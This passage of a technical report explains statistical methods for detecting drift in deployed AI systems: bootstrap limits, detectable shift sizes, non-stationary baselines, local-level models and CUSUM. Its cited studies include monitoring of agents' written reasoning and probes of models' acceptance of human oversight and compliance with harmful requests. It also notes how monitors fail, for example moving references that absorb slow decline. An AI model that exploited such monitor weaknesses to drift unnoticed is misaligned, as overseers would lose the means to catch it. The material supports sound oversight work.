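If the operator is going to simulate anyway, the simulated statistics can replace the chi-squared distribution altogether. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. It follows the recipe for a frozen reference model, but adds a bias correction and the fit of the shared model:

1. Fit the AR model to the reference window and correct φ for bias.
2. Simulate 360 consecutive values from this model, after a start-up stretch that is thrown away. The first 300 are the artificial reference and the last 60 the artificial monitoring window. If weeks passed between the real windows, simulate those weeks too and discard them.
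3. Fit the reference model, the monitoring model and the shared model to the artificial data, and compute Λ. If AIC chose the number of lags, let it choose again.
4. Repeat this 1,999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of artificial statistics at least as large as the real one, divided by 2,000.

Refitting matters because the estimation errors of a short window inflate Λ. A simulation that kept φ fixed at 0.6 in every fit would leave out most of these errors. In step 2, the operator can also account for heavy tails by drawing the innovations from the reference residuals instead of a normal distribution.

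O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, measured how well such a procedure works. They simulated 5,000 AR(1) series of 100 values without any change and tested each for a break at an unknown date, at a nominal rate of 10 per cent. The table gives the actual false-alarm rates:

| φ | Constant only, large-sample limit | Constant only, simulated limit | Constant and φ, large-sample limit | Constant and φ, simulated limit |
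|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.1% | 10.6% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 32.0% | 11.4% | 30.1% | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 43.4% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 12.8% |

These series resembled economic data and the test searched over dates, so part of the excess may come from the search rather than the short sample. The repair is still convincing. The remaining excess came largely from the downward bias of φ, which made the simulated series less persistent than the original ones. When O'Reilly and Whelan corrected φ first, in a closely related version of the procedure, the rate for the constant at φ = 0.95 was 10.5 per cent. The choice of limit can also change the result on real data. For inflation in the euro area, the large-sample limit gave a p-value of 0.013 for a change in the constant, while the simulated limits gave no significant result.

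They fitted the simulation model to the whole series, which is natural when nobody knows where a break might be. An operator with a fixed boundary should fit it to the reference alone. In the running example, the shared model has a φ of 0.645, inflated by the shift the test is meant to detect. Simulating from it would raise the limit and somewhat reduce the test's power.

A simulation from one unchanged model also assumes that the noise has not changed. The full test includes this in its hypothesis, but an operator who tests only the mean may want to allow for noisier deployment data. When O'Reilly and Whelan tripled the standard deviation of the noise halfway through the series, the test of the constant using the ordinary simulation raised false alarms in 19.4 per cent of cases at φ = 0.5. A wild bootstrap, which keeps each residual in its place and flips its sign at random, reduced this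 to 11.3 per cent.

Canepa and Godfrey (2007) compared the two uses of simulation for likelihood-ratio tests in autoregressive moving-average models and found that the simulated p-value controlled false alarms better than the simulated Bartlett correction. With modern computers, there is little reason to prefer the Bartlett correction unless each model fit is slow.

### When the simulated windows have the wrong lengths

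Splitting the reference into two halves many times to see how much they differ is a shortcut that can fail badly, as *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows. The paper proposes that banks monitor AI agents through the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. An embedding model turns each piece of reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. The reference is the average of these lists over 500 validation runs, and the drift measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the reference and the average over the latest 100 production runs.

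The halves contain 250 runs each, so the variance of their difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. For the real comparison, it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The drift measure behaves like a squared distance, so without drift it is on average 1.5 times as large in production as between the halves. In the simulation, sound agents exceeded the nominal 5 per cent limit about 90 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Nagaraj then drew artificial windows of 500 and 100 runs from the validation data, with replacement, and set the limit from those. All ten sound agents stayed below the new limit, and all seven agents with deliberate drift exceeded it by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3.

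The failure was so extreme because the drift measure combines 128 numbers. Their random errors average out, so the measure hardly varies between windows, and a 50 per cent error in its expected size puts nearly every window over the limit. The same mistake has a smaller effect on a single metric. Splitting the running example's 300 reference values into halves of 150 also understates the variance by a factor of 1.5, but would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5 to 11 per cent.

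The study shows the mistake more convincingly than it shows that the fix works. The embeddings were random vectors, no language model produced any reasoning, and the injected drift was large. At the false-alarm rates the paper sets for its three classes of agent, ten sound agents would all pass in more than half of such runs, so one run without false alarms is weak evidence that the rates are right. The resampling also treats runs as independent. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their limit can be too low for autocorrelated production data and suggest block resampling as future work.

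### The smallest shift the test can detect

Correct limits do not make a small drift visible. For a change in the mean, the calculation is short. A 5 per cent test signals when the difference between the averages exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to signal 80 per cent of the time, the true shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean in 80 per cent of cases. The smallest detectable shift is therefore 2.8 standard errors:

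δ = 2.8 σ_x √[ ((1+φ)/(1-φ)) (1/n0 + 1/n1) ]

Here σ_x is the standard deviation of the metric, 1.25 in the running example, not that of the innovations. With 300 reference values and 60 deployment values, δ is 0.79 σ_x, or about one point on the violation score. The operator therefore has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6, but a smaller chance of detecting one from 5 to 5.5. If the data were independent, δ would be 0.40 σ_x. With only 20 deployment values, δ is 1.29 σ_x, so the score would have to rise to about 6.6 for the same chance of detection. Raising the power from 80 to 90 per cent makes each δ 1.16 times as large.

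Uncertainty about φ also makes the formula's result uncertain. Three hundred reference values determine φ only to within about 0.09 either way, so δ in the example could be anything from 0.70 to 0.92 σ_x.

Changes in persistence are harder to detect. By the same reasoning, a test of φ alone with 60 deployment values can detect a change only if φ rises from 0.6 to about 0.9. With 20 values, φ would have to reach about 1, where the series is no longer stationary. A test of the innovation variance is more sensitive. With 60 values, it can detect a rise of about a third in the standard deviation. So of the two altered processes that had the same histogram earlier in this report, the operator would probably notice the one with larger hourly surprises and miss the one with longer bad spells.

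### Why a short reference sets a floor

As the monitoring window grows, 1/n1 shrinks towards zero, but 1/n0 stays where it is. The table gives the smallest detectable shift for φ = 0.6, in units of σ_x:

| Deployment values | 60 reference values | 300 reference values | 3,000 reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
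| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With 300 reference values, the operator knows the old mean only to within about 0.28 points, so even a perfect measurement of the new mean could not show whether a level of 5.2 was a change. A long reference does not help in the first days after release, as the row for 20 values shows. It becomes useful later, when the operator has weeks of deployment data and wants to find smaller drifts.

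The operator has to consider the floor before release, because nobody can collect more pre-deployment data afterwards. To detect a shift of 0.2 σ_x at φ = 0.6, the reference needs more than 784 hourly values, or almost 33 days, however long the monitoring lasts. If the reference and monitoring windows are equally long, each needs twice that. Few trial runs last so long, which is a practical reason to add the first weeks after launch to the reference once the operator has checked them.

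### Why sampling more often helps little

Measuring more often during the same 60 hours would add little information. The 60 hourly scores are already worth about 15 independent values, and continuous measurement would raise that only to 15.3. An operator on a tight budget could instead measure every three hours and pay for a third of the grading, which would raise δ only from 0.79 to 0.85 σ_x.

Grading more outputs reduces sampling noise, but it may barely improve the average over a whole window. When the score is measured on 304 outputs an hour, sampling noise makes up half the variance of each hourly value. This noise is independent from hour to hour, so it largely averages out over 60 hours, while the slow fluctuations do not. Grading three times as many outputs therefore lowers the standard error of the 60-hour average only from 0.36 to 0.34 points. Keeping the original grading rate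 and waiting another 60 hours would lower it to about 0.26.

### An instrument that states its own resolution

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest change it could have detected, which few evaluations of AI systems do. It tests whether fine-tuning changes the tendencies of two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One set of questions concerns self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources it does not need, and another concerns its acceptance of human oversight. Both sets have 30 questions in six paraphrases. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies the answers.

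To check the false-alarm rate, Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer everything twice and compared the two samples, whose true difference is zero. The 95 per cent intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. That is three in 120, and about six were expected, so the intervals do not appear too narrow. Any operator can repeat this check by sending the same probes twice on the same day.

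An error estimate from repeated samples covers only the randomness of the answers and their classification. Readings of the unmodified Qwen model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 points, roughly the smallest drift the instrument can detect. An operator comparing March with June would face such differences too, so the repeated samples should also come from different days and servers.

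The smallest detectable drift, again 2.8 standard errors, ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest and oversight. It was about 3 points for self-interest when Qwen reasoned before answering, because the model then gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time and its answers varied little. For Llama, which gave the desired answer about 63 per cent of the time, it was 8 to 11 points. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the test would usually miss a model that began to comply with one more request in ten. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since classification accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability.

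Answers to six paraphrases of one question resemble each other, as neighbouring hours in a metric series do, and this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions. Rare behaviour requires much larger samples. Telling a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and many published rates are in this range.

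When a comparison finds nothing, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval for the change. An operator can do the same. If the two averages in the running example differed by only 0.3 points, the test would find no significant drift, but the interval would run from -0.3 to 0.9, which is compatible with a rise of 0.9 points, or 18 per cent of the reference level. Even a narrow range holds only for the configuration that was measured. After fine-tuning on data that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen stayed within 3 points of its benign counterpart on self-interest when it reasoned first, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning switched off.

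## Series that were never stationary

The tests so far assume that the reference has a constant mean, persistence and innovation variance, but many metrics never did. Scores vary over the working week, improve slowly as engineers adjust prompts, or jump when developers ship a release. Fitting an AR model with constant parameters to such a series can cause two problems. If the monitoring window covers a different part of the pattern from the reference, the test signals drift that doesn't matter. If the pattern lies inside the reference, the model treats it as persistence, which makes a real change harder to detect.

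Weekends are an example of the first problem. Suppose the violation score is always 1 point higher on Saturdays and Sundays. If weekend hours make up 20 per cent of the reference and 80 per cent of the monitoring window, as in the earlier mismatch, the averages differ by 0.6 points without any drift. This difference is 1.7 standard errors, so a correctly calibrated 5 per cent test of the mean signals drift in about 40 per cent of such windows.

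### Strong persistence or a step

The second problem is easiest to see with a release halfway through the reference. Suppose it raises the score by d standard deviations and changes nothing else. Every value now lies an extra d/2 above or below the overall mean, which adds d²/4 to the variance (in units of the old variance). Neighbouring values are nearly always on the same side of the step, so the covariance at lag 1 grows by the same amount. An AR(1) model with a single mean then gives

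φ_fitted ≈ (φ + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

The table applies this to the running example, with φ = 0.6. The last column shows the smallest later shift that a test of the mean would detect with 80 per cent power in 60 deployment values, if the operator trusted the fitted model.

| Step inside the reference, in standard deviations | Fitted φ | Smallest detectable shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
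| None | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.79 |

The length of the series does not appear in the formula, so a longer reference with the same step in the middle has the same problem. A trend or a daily cycle has much the same effect. The likelihood-ratio test may also signal for the wrong reason, because a monitoring window without a step will look less persistent than the reference. With a step of two standard deviations, the gap in φ is 0.2, or roughly two standard errors.

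Economists know this problem from a long dispute over whether shocks to an economy last. A series has a unit root if, like a random walk, it never returns to a fixed level or trend after a shock. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when the series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, even in very long samples. When he allowed for a break at the 1929 crash, he rejected the unit root in 11 of 14 American macroeconomic series. He also rejected it for postwar output after allowing for slower growth after 1973. On this reading, only the shocks of 1929 and 1973 had lasting effects.

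The conclusion depends on treating those two events as interventions from outside the process. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to fixing the dates in advance, because economists already knew the history when they chose them. Later work, surveyed in Byrne and Perman's *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (2006), distinguishes dates that the analyst takes as given from those the analyst estimates. An operator is in a better position than Perron because the release log gives dates that do not depend on the metric. The model can therefore have a separate mean for each release.

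A step at a release may not count as drift. Hinder and colleagues give another example of a process that drifts but is stationary by their definition, in which a random rule assigns the labels in a data stream and a new random rule replaces it every N observations. Frequent releases can resemble this. If the level moves around a stable average from one release to the next, an operator could accept that movement as ordinary fluctuation. But the reference would then have to cover many releases, because ten releases provide only ten draws of the level, however many hours each one lasts.

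### What the Dickey-Fuller and KPSS tests can settle

The Dickey-Fuller test takes the unit root as its starting hypothesis. It regresses each change on the previous value:

x_t - x_(t-1) = c + (φ - 1) x_(t-1) + e_t

Under a random walk, φ - 1 is zero. The t-statistic does not have its usual distribution in that case, and the 5 per cent limit is about -2.9 instead of -1.6. When the fitted φ is well below 1, the statistic is approximately

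t ≈ -(1 - φ) / √((1 - φ²)/n)

For φ = 0.6 this gives a statistic of -8.7 with 300 values, -3.9 with 60 and -2.2 with 20. So the test will nearly always reject a random walk in the reference window, usually in the 60-hour window and seldom in a 20-hour one. If the 60 hours contain a step of two standard deviations halfway through, the fitted φ rises to 0.8 and the statistic to -2.6, so the test usually fails to reject a random walk even though the series is not one.

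Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock, in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, propose a modified Dickey–Fuller test with substantially more power when the mean or trend is unknown. It is a better choice than the original, but it is still limited by the information in the window. Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series*, recommends looking at the range of plausible persistence values as well as the result of the test for whether persistence equals 1, and finds that this range is typically wide.

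The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, reverses the hypotheses and starts from stationarity. If S_t is the sum of the first t deviations from the window's average, the statistic is

K = Σ S_t² / (n² × long-run variance)

Under stationarity, K averages about 1/6 and exceeds 0.463 in 5 per cent of cases. A random walk stays far from its average for long stretches, so its sums become large. The test is vulnerable to errors in the long-run variance. If the operator uses the ordinary variance at φ = 0.6, K is four times too large and the test wrongly rejects stationarity about half the time. Bartlett weights with a bandwidth of 10 reduce that rate to about 8 per cent, before allowing for noise in the estimate.

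The KPSS test can reject stationarity but can't identify the kind of non-stationarity. In a series of 300 values, a single step of one standard deviation in the middle raises the test statistic K by about 1, well over the limit for rejection. The test can therefore confirm that something in the reference needs attention, and the Dickey-Fuller test can sometimes rule out a random walk, but with 60 values neither can distinguish a step from strong persistence. A plot with the release dates marked is more useful for that.

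### Seasonal terms and covariates

If the cause of the pattern is known, the operator can put it in the model. A daily cycle in hourly data needs only two coefficients:

x_t = μ + a cos(2πt/24) + b sin(2πt/24) + u_t

where u_t follows an AR model. A cycle with a sharper shape needs further pairs with periods of 12 and 8 hours. This is much cheaper than a separate effect for each of the 168 hours in a week, which a two-week reference would have to estimate from two values each. Both windows share a and b, while the mean, the persistence and the innovation variance may differ between them, so the test still has three restrictions.

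Other known influences, such as the share of medical questions, can be added as covariates in the same way. A covariate must not be a result of the drift. Suppose a model update makes answers longer, and longer answers break policy more often. If the statistical model adjusts for answer length, the extra violations will count as an effect of length and the test will show no drift, even though users receive more violations than before.

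A second series can control for unmeasured influences. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses one to analyse support tickets about an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Tickets about interviews rose by 3.7 per cent a month from May to September 2026, which was not a significant increase. Tickets about technical issues, which the same users file on the same system, rose faster. Relative to these, interview tickets fell by 9.9 per cent a month (t = -2.69). The regression included an effect for each day of the week and used a Newey-West long-run variance with seven lags. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. Relative to all other ticket categories, interview tickets fell by 23.2 per cent, which Zhang and Esposito consider too large because the firm was still introducing new categories.

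### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. It turns a random walk into independent noise and a straight trend into a constant, so it is the standard treatment for series with a unit root.

However, differencing also removes most of the evidence for a lasting shift. If the score rises from 5 to 6 and stays there, the shift raises only one hourly change, by 1 point. That change would not stand out in the running example, where hourly changes have a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Averaging the changes doesn't help, because the scores in between cancel out and the average of 60 successive changes is the last score minus the first, divided by 60. The rise is 0.57 standard deviations of the difference between the last and first scores, compared with 2.8 standard errors when the operator compares the averages of the original scores.

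Subtracting the value from the same hour a week earlier removes a stable weekly pattern and keeps a step visible for longer, but only for one week, because after that the comparison values are at the new level too. Differencing makes sense if the metric is a random walk, or if the operator wants to know whether a trend has become steeper.

### Matched and moving references

An operator who does not want to model the cycle can instead match the windows, comparing each monitoring window only with the same hours of earlier weeks. For a window that runs from Friday noon to Sunday midnight, a two-week reference contains two matching stretches, or 120 hours. At φ = 0.6, the smallest detectable shift is then 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 for the full 300 hours of a series without a cycle, so matching loses little precision. But the comparison depends on only two weekends, and if one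 of them was unusual, the operator is unlikely to notice.

Many monitoring systems use a moving reference, such as the 300 hours before the current 60-hour window. This reference adapts to seasons and releases, but also to a slow decline. Suppose the violation score rises by 0.001 points an hour. The midpoints of the reference and the current window are always 180 hours apart, so their means differ by 0.18 points on average, about half a standard error. A test at the 5 per cent level will raise an alarm in 8 per cent of windows. Over a year, the operator would see about 12 alarms instead of the seven expected by chance, while the score rose from 5 to almost 14. With a frozen reference, a window would have an 80 per cent chance of raising an alarm by six weeks.

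Starting a new reference at each release can also hide a gradual decline across releases, since each one can make the system slightly worse than the last. The operator can use a recent reference to find sudden changes and still compare every window with the original reference. If the original reference has to change, someone should decide that explicitly and record how far the new level is from the one the organisation first approved.

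### The local-level model

Rather than removing slow movement, the operator can measure it. In the local-level model, each reading is the true level plus measurement noise, and the level takes a small random step each period:

x_t = μ_t + ν_t, and μ_(t+1) = μ_t + η_t

The noise ν_t has variance R and the steps η_t have variance q. The level is constant if q is zero, but if q is large, old readings soon stop being useful for estimating the current level.

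A calculation known as the Kalman filter keeps track of what the operator knows about the level. Let P be the variance of the current estimate. Before the next reading, P grows by q, because the level may have moved. The reading then reduces it to 1/(1/P + 1/R). Each reading also has a forecast error v_t, whose variance F_t is the value of P just before the reading plus R. These errors give the likelihood:

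ln L = -½ Σ [ln(2πF_t) + v_t²/F_t]

The operator finds the q with the highest likelihood and compares it with q = 0:

Λ = 2 [ln L(best q) - ln L(0)]

In the simplest theory, the correct 5 per cent limit for Λ is 2.71, rather than the usual 3.84 for one restriction. The usual limit is valid only if estimates can fall on both sides of the true value, but a variance cannot be negative. When the level is constant, every sample that would have given a negative estimate of q gives exactly zero instead, and Λ = 0. In that theory this happens half the time, so Λ exceeds any positive limit only half as often as a chi-squared variable does. An operator who used 3.84 would have a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent and miss more real movement.

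Even the halved distribution is approximate in this model. With evenly spaced and equally precise readings, a small positive q improves the likelihood only if the KPSS statistic exceeds 1/6, its average when there is no drift. The statistic's distribution is skewed, so without drift this happens in only about a third of samples. The limit of 2.71 is therefore probably still somewhat too high, and simulation is safer with few readings.

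The model also assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next, which is false for the hourly scores of the running example. Matching the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the hourly changes gives q = 0.75 and R = 0.25, although the true level never moves. The fitted model's forecast of the score 60 hours ahead has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, but the correct value is 1.25. It is better to fit the model to daily or weekly averages, or to use a version with AR noise.

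### How fast a deployed interviewing agent moved

In a working paper of October 2026, Zhang and Esposito fitted a local-level model to human ratings of Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara handled roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews, held from late March to late August 2026, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They scored nine areas, including latency, coherence and audio quality, and the reliability index is the average of these scores. They also flagged critical failures, such as a lost session or audio badly out of sync with the video.

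Scores depended more on the reviewer than on the date. Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. On the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, yet B flagged fewer critical failures. Batch explained 1.4 per cent of the variance in individual scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 per cent. The raw averages showed no trend, but after adjustment for the reviewers, the index rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. In reviewer A's scores alone, it rose by 0.12 a month.

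The local-level model then smoothed the 14 adjusted batch averages. The smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August, with a standard error of 0.07. The critical-failure rate rose from 2.8 per cent to a peak of 6.3 per cent in early May, then fell to 2.5 per cent.

Three releases changed the agent's behaviour during the study. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each release with the two before. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations at the release of 12 April, did not change on 16 July and rose by 0.12 on 29 July. Critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points at the April release, so the agent seemed to improve on one measure and get worse on another. On 23 April, the model vendor launched a new version that the firm did not adopt, and the index moved by only 0.02. These comparisons are rough. The p-value for the April rise is 0.008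 if the standard error treats recordings as independent and 0.29 if it treats batches as independent.

The study estimated the weekly step three times to find out how much of the movement the releases explain. The second and third versions let the level jump freely at certain dates and excluded those jumps from q. The table gives the standard deviation of one week's movement with its 95 per cent interval.

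| Dates at which the level may jump freely | Index, in standard deviations | Critical failures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 (0.041 to 0.142) | 0.93 (0.26 to 2.11) |
| The three releases | 0.086 (0.041 to 0.180) | 0.76 (0.19 to 2.02) |
| The three releases and late May | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.151) | 0.67 (0.00 to 2.39) |

Removing the releases did not reduce the estimated movement of the index, and the likelihood-ratio test still rejected a constant level (p < 0.001). Most of the movement therefore happened between logged releases. Zhang and Esposito do not give this share as a percentage, and dividing the estimate after removal by the one before would not give a meaningful figure, because the result exceeds 100 per cent. For critical failures, removing the releases reduced the weekly movement slightly, but it remained significant (p = 0.01).

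The index's largest shift, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the April release, and nothing in the log explains it. When the model allowed a free jump there (third row), the estimated weekly movement fell to zero, so the index seems to have moved in a few steps rather than continuously. But the analysts chose this period because they had seen a jump in it, and only eight of the 13 gaps between batches then remained to estimate q. The interval still includes 0.086, so slow movement between the steps remains possible. The step also coincided with the weeks when reviewer B joined. An error in the reviewer adjustment could have contributed, since the gap between A's and B's scores varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared. Such an error cannot explain the whole improvement, because reviewer A's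 own scores also rose.

The estimates also indicate how long an evaluation remains useful. If P is the variance of the latest estimate, the uncertainty after h weeks without a new batch is √(P + qh). With the second-row estimate of q, this uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the largest change at a release, after about five weeks (95 per cent interval 1 to 21). The calculation assumes continuous movement, so a sudden step could make the evaluation outdated sooner.

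Zhang and Esposito do not attribute the unexplained movement to the agent alone. Someone may have changed a configuration outside the code repository, or the vendor may have updated the model under the same version name. The candidates also changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17 to 27 per cent between March and May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79 per cent in April to 44 per cent in August. A fault could also overwrite the recording when a candidate reconnected, so some critical failures may have been recording faults. The paper is preliminary and covers one agent at one firm, with no unevaluated comparison group. It is better evidence that a release log can omit large changes than of how fast AI agents usually drift.

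### Testing for a change that matters

If a metric is always moving a little, a test of the hypothesis that it hasn't changed at all will eventually reject that hypothesis, and more data makes this happen sooner. In the running example, suppose the mean has risen by 0.2 points, which is too small to act on. With 3,000 values in each window, a test at the 5 per cent level signals drift 87 per cent of the time.

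The alternative is a tolerance, like the margin in SageMaker's t-test. If μ_0 is the baseline and Δ the tolerated size, the hypotheses become

H0: |μ - μ_0| ≤ Δ against H1: |μ - μ_0| > Δ

For two windows, the operator signals when the averages differ by more than Δ plus 1.645 standard errors. Without the added margin, a true change of exactly Δ would trigger an alarm about half the time. The factor is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because, for any sizeable Δ, only one end of the tolerated range matters at a time. With Δ = 0.5 and the running example's standard error of 0.35, the limit is 1.08 points. The test then signals 5 per cent of the time if the true change is exactly 0.5, and 80 per cent of the time if it is about 1.4.

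Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, extends this idea to a level that varies over a whole monitoring period. The baseline can be a fixed target, such as 95 per cent accuracy, the initial level, or the average over a first period. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Estimate the current level by fitting a straight line to the readings around each moment, with less weight on those further away.
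2. Repeat this with a bandwidth smaller by a factor of √2, double the result and subtract the first estimate, which cancels most of the distortion from smoothing.
3. Estimate the long-run variance from the differences between sums of neighbouring blocks of readings. A slowly moving level largely cancels out of these differences.
4. Signal when the estimated level is further from the baseline than Δ plus a safety margin.

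The margin has to cover the largest random deviation in the period. At the 5 per cent level, the margin is (ℓ + 2.97/ℓ) standard errors of the smoothed level, where 2.97 comes from the Gumbel distribution and ℓ grows very slowly with the length of the period. With ℓ = 2, it is 3.5 standard errors. The theory requires that the level changes smoothly, that the noise is stationary and its autocorrelation fades quickly, and that the monitoring has a fixed end date.

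Heinrichs tested the procedure on simulated accuracy readings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, over five periods of 40, 100 or 200 readings. The table shows how often it signalled when the deviation never exceeded Δ, so every signal was a false alarm.

| True accuracy | Δ | Noise | 40 readings | 100 readings | 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 90% | 1 point | independent | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
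| Constant at 90% | 1 point | AR(1), φ = 0.25 | 16.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Drops abruptly from 90% to 70% | 20 points | independent | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Drops abruptly from 90% to 70% | 20 points | AR(1), φ = 0.25 | 25.5% | 21.2% | 14.8% |

Even weak autocorrelation pushes the false-alarm rate far above 5 per cent when the periods are short. The abrupt drop also violates the smoothness assumption, although this has little effect when the noise is independent. The procedure would probably perform worse on a metric with φ = 0.6, so an operator should simulate the limit from the reference before relying on the theoretical one. The paper's other experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks on artificial data, so they do not show how the procedure performs on a metric from a language model.

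The operator has to choose the tolerance Δ, because statistics cannot determine it. Heinrichs justifies having a tolerance by arguing that only a substantial decline is worth the cost of retraining or replacing a model. For a safety metric, the harm from additional violations may matter more than the cost of an intervention. The operator should set Δ before seeing the deployment data and must measure change from a fixed baseline, since a moving one would absorb a slow decline. The tolerance can also differ by direction. Heinrichs's test also signals for improvements, because an unexplained improvement deserves investigation, but an operator might tolerate a larger fall in violations than a rise.

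A test of this kind favours the system, because it may raise no alarm simply for lack of data. An operator who has to demonstrate that the deviation is tolerable should reverse the hypotheses and declare the system within bounds only if the difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below Δ. With Δ = 0.5, the 60 deployment values of the running example could never pass, since 1.645 standard errors come to 0.58 points. The operator would need about 750 hourly values, or a month of deployment, for an unchanged system to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

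## Continuous monitoring when the time of change is unknown

The two-window tests need a boundary that the operator chose in advance. Continuous monitoring has no such boundary, because a fault or a vendor update can come at any time, and every additional look is another opportunity for a false alarm. An operator who runs a 5 per cent test on each of 90 independent days will get at least one false alarm with probability

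1 - 0.95^90 = 0.99

The probability of at least one false alarm is lower if successive tests share data. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated series of 100 independent normal values with a mean of zero. After every value from the 20th onwards, they tested at the 5 per cent level whether the mean of all the values so far differed from zero. Only 23 per cent of the series produced a false alarm, compared with the 98.4 per cent expected from 81 independent tests, because each sample contained almost all of the previous one. The average series had 4.1 significant results, as expected from 81 tests at that level, but these were concentrated in the 23 per cent, at about 18 per series. A long run of alarms from such a test is therefore little stronger evidence of drift than a single alarm.

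### Run lengths, delays and horizons

The average run length of a monitor is the expected number of observations until it raises an alarm. When there is no drift, a longer average run length means false alarms are rarer. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, can still raise a false alarm much sooner. If the chance of a false alarm is the same every hour, the first one comes within 693 hours half the time and within 60 hours 6 per cent of the time. An operator can instead limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed horizon. Keeping it at 5 per cent over 90 days, or 2,160 hourly values, requires an average run length of about 42,000 hours, which is nearly five years. Such a strict limit makes sense if an alarm automatically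 withdraws the system from use, but a shorter run length and faster detection are usually better if an alarm takes up only half an hour of an engineer's time.

Ackerman and colleagues point out that one false alarm per 100 observations may look acceptable in an experiment but would be far too frequent if each alarm led to retraining. They suggest that a rate such as one in 5,000 may be necessary, and that many published experiments use streams too short to check it.

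### Overlapping windows

Many monitors test a sliding window after every new value. If the window holds 100 values, consecutive windows share 99 of them, so the test results are strongly correlated even when the values are independent. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, measured the effect of this correlation using independent normal values. They compared each window with a fixed reference using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and set the threshold so that each test had a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000.

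With independent tests, the average run length would have been 1,000. With a reference of 3,000 values and a window of 100, it was about 11 times as long, averaged over 250 runs. With a window of 500, it was 72 times as long. The operator gets fewer false alarms but has unknowingly accepted slower detection in exchange. An operator willing to accept one false alarm in 1,000 observations could have used a much lower threshold.

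Autocorrelation in the metric itself has the opposite effect and shortens the run length. In the running example, an ordinary t-test on a 60-hour window has a false-alarm rate of 33 per cent, and overlapping the windows clusters those alarms without changing their rate. The two errors would cancel only by luck, so the threshold has to come from a calculation or simulation that accounts for both overlap and autocorrelation.

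A constant threshold also makes false alarms more likely at some times than at others. Ackerman and colleagues avoid this with a change point model, a method by Ross and Adams. After each new value, the method splits the series at every possible point, compares the two parts, and keeps the largest difference. The threshold for this difference rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at the next step, given that none has occurred so far, stays constant. Ackerman and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier's confidence scores, but they drew the scores at random from a fixed set, so the thresholds were not tested on autocorrelated data.

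### The CUSUM

Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 for detecting small but lasting shifts. If z_t is the distance of a value from the reference mean, in standard deviations, then

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t - k)

with S_0 = 0, and the monitor signals when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, successive values of 1.0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give sums of 0.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.4. Several moderately high values can thus cause an alarm that none of them would cause alone. Because the sum never falls below zero, a long run of good hours does not delay the response to later bad ones. A second CUSUM with the signs reversed detects decreases.

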